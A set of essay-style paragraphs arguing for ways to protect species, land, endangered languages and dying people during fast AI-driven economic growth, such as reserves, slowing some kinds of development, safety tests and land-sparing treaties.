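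Recording costs little, and one party can do it without asking its rivals. A copy can almost fully replace an ordinary printed book, but recordings are a poor substitute for a language that children still speak. Having a copy also tempts people to destroy things they would otherwise have kept. A sensible rule would allow destruction only when the copy would serve every purpose anyone has been able to name, and would keep the original in doubtful cases.

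A reserve protects things nobody knows about, such as unnamed insects and the links between species. That makes it the best choice for people who are unsure of their values, because they have to predict less about what they will later value. It has to contain many different kinds of places, since one large rainforest would not protect a desert wildflower. People who live there must also be free to leave and to change how they live.

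Slowing growth gives people more time for other measures, such as surveys, treaties and lessons with the last speakers of a language. But it doesn't stop losses with other causes, such as the habitat farmers are clearing now, and Bostrom's work on delay shows how many people could die if AI would otherwise have brought cures. Slowing some activities more than others can avoid much of this conflict. Robot factories threaten forests far more than medical research does, so limiting how fast factories multiply could spare the forests without slowing the search for cures much, though it might still delay the equipment needed to treat everyone.

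MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways to slow the rise of AI. A country or alliance far ahead of its rivals could use its lead to pause at the most dangerous time. Governments could require safety tests, though they would probably need an international agreement to keep the strict ones from falling behind. Developers could also start the process earlier, so that it took longer and its fastest phase was less extreme. This last option might help institutions keep up, but it would do little for forests unless people used the extra time to protect them.

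None of the four amendments does much for dying people or for languages that are losing their speakers. Helping them depends less on restraint than on early work on cures, better brain preservation for those who want it, and money for communities that want to raise their children in their own language. This means spending some of the new wealth as it arrives, before people have finished deciding how to use it. The sums would be small for a fast-growing economy, and most people would approve of them without long reflection.

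The amendments work best together. People could set aside a varied half of the land, survey the other half before building on it, and limit waste heat by treaty. Even without a treaty on land, and in the worst stage of a race, sparing half the land would reduce their 99% share by about one percentage point. If they later decided that they had protected too much, they could quickly open more land to industry, but they could not undo the losses from protecting too little. The rules should therefore be easy to tighten and hard to loosen while people are still deciding how much to protect.
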